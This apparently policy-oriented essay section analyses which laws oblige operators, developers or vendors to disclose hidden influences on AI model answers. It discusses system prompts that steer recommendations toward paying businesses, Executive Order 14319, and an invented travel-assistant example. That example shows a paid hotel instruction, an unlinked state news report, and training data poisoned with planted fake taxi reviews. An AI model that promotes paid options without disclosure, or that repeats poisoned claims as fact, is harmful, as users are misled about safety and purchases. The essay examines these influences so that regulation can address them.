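The bank in the earlier examples is in a stronger position. Anyone who uses a bank's own assistant expects it to promote the bank's loans, so there is no unexpected connection to disclose. Calling a loan the cheapest available when it isn't would be deceptive, and US banking regulators enforce their own rules against such deception. But an assistant that recommends the bank's loan without mentioning a cheaper one elsewhere may not break any rule on endorsements, even though users wouldn't see the harmful part of the bank's instruction.

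European consumer law leads to similar results. The European Commission says that the ban on misleading omissions still applies to chatbots that comply with Article 50. The directive that contains this ban also forbids traders to show search results without disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. An assistant that compares hotels on request does much the same job as a search page, so its operator would be unwise to assume that the rule covers only lists of links.

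### System prompts that only a government sees

None of these laws gives ordinary users a right to read a system prompt, but the US government requires more openness about the language models its agencies buy. Under Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet the openness requirement by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results.

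The White House budget office followed with instructions to agencies in December 2025. Every vendor of a language model has to supply basic documents, such as a model card and an acceptable use policy. Agencies can also ask about system prompts, content filters and any changes other companies made before the model reached the agency.

In principle this is the broadest of the duties, because it concerns what the developer wanted the model to do. But it covers only federal purchases and ideological judgements, so a commercial instruction could remain in the prompt without breaking the order. The information also goes to the agency, not the public. What counts as ideological is contested, and the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. A vendor that fears losing a contract might change accurate answers that officials dislike.

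A disclosed prompt also goes out of date. If a vendor shared its prompt only when it signed the contract, the agency would miss an overnight edit like the one that led Grok to bring up South Africa. An agency would do well to require a log of changes. It should also test the model's answers itself, because Neumann and colleagues question whether models follow their prompts.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a comparable arrangement. Companies that sign its safety chapter send reports on their most capable models to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models. These reports include the system prompt, but users don't see them either.

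### One answer with three hidden influences

Suppose that someone asks a travel site's assistant whether it is safe to visit a certain capital city, and what to book. The assistant replies:

> "Yes, the city is safe, and the protests ended in March. Stay at the Hotel Miramar, the best choice for a first visit. From the airport, take a Zuvo, the most reliable taxi service."

This example is invented. The assistant got the news about the protests from the country's state news agency, the only outlet to report that they had ended, and gave no link. The hotel pays the travel site, which uses its system prompt to tell the assistant to recommend the hotel. The praise for Zuvo comes from training data that included a fake customer review, which a marketing firm working for the taxi company had planted on hundreds of forum pages.

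| Part of the answer | Who has a duty to disclose something | What the user would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | The provider, under Article 50 in the EU | An AI wrote it |
| Hotel Miramar | The travel site, under consumer law in the EU and US | The hotel paid |
| The protests | Nobody | Nothing |
| Zuvo | The model's developer, under the training-data laws | At most, the names of some forums, in a separate document |

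The hotel's payment is the only influence the user would learn about from the answer itself. A "Sponsored" label would still not show which hotel the assistant would have chosen without the payment. A federal agency that had bought the assistant for its staff might find the instruction by asking for the system prompt, but the executive order would give the agency no reason to object to a preference for a hotel.

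A 2024 FTC rule and EU consumer law both ban the fake reviews. The bans apply to the marketing firm and its client, and neither is likely to admit to the reviews. The developer may never have known about them, and the travel site, which only rents the model, had even less chance of finding them.

The rules on political advertising don't cover the news agency's report on the protests, because the agency published an ordinary article and paid nobody to carry it. If the agency were under EU sanctions, as RT and Sputnik are, the law would restrict the distribution of its content instead of requiring a label. Without such sanctions, the assistant can legally repeat the report as fact. Apart from the payment for the hotel, this is the easiest of the three influences to disclose, since the software had the article's address and the agency's ownership is public. It also matters most to the traveller,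 who may walk into a protest that is still going on.
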